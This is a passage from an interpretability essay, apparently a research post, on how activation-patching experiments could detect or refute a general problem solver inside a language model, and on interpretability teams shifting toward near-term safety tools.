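When training a model on one kind of problem improves its performance on another, the gain could come from a shared solver, better reading of the problems, or habits such as checking an answer. Training on puzzles has often improved performance in maths, but the studies did not trace the gains to particular components of the model.

To check for a general solver, researchers could train a model on Sudoku, test it on scheduling without written reasoning, and then copy activations from the original model into the trained one. If restoring the original activations in one set of components removed the gains on both Sudoku and scheduling, but not an unrelated gain such as better formatting, a shared solver would be the most natural explanation. If only Sudoku improved, or if the two gains depended on different components, the results would suggest narrow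 solvers.

This test can also mislead if the model already has a good solver and Sudoku training only teaches it to translate grids into a form the solver can use. Performance on scheduling would then not improve, even though both tasks use the same solver. Training on a problem family that the model already translates well but solves badly would reduce this risk.

### How far a refutation could go

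One strong positive result could confirm that a model has a general solver. Researchers would need a nearly complete account of how the model produces its answers to rule one out, because they would have to show that nothing in the network fits the description.

Nobody has such an account of a frontier model, and two leading teams have turned to more immediate goals. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks fully by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed focus partly because there is a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and partly because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is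 much better at this than earlier Claude models, so the team sees an urgent need for ways to monitor activations. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The newer tools could help researchers find a solver but not rule one out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for translating activations into text might reveal a candidate solution or a rejected guess that nobody had thought to look for, and researchers could then test it by intervention. But the descriptions can be wrong, and finding no mention of a search in them would be very weak evidence that none took place.

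In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers a case for optimism about complete accounts of models, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the detailed evidence comes from image models, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds, a thorough search that found no solver would be stronger evidence against one than it is today. Researchers would still have much work to do to determine which procedure thousands of neurons carry out together, especially if different examples use different neurons.

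Researchers could make a more limited refutation without explaining the whole network. They could choose ten unrelated families of problems and identify the components that solve each one. The refutation would require that a separate set of components for each family account for nearly all of the model's correct answers, and that the model fail on new kinds of rule that need no more steps than the problems it can solve. A general solver might still exist somewhere in the network, but it would contribute almost nothing to the model's success on those problems.
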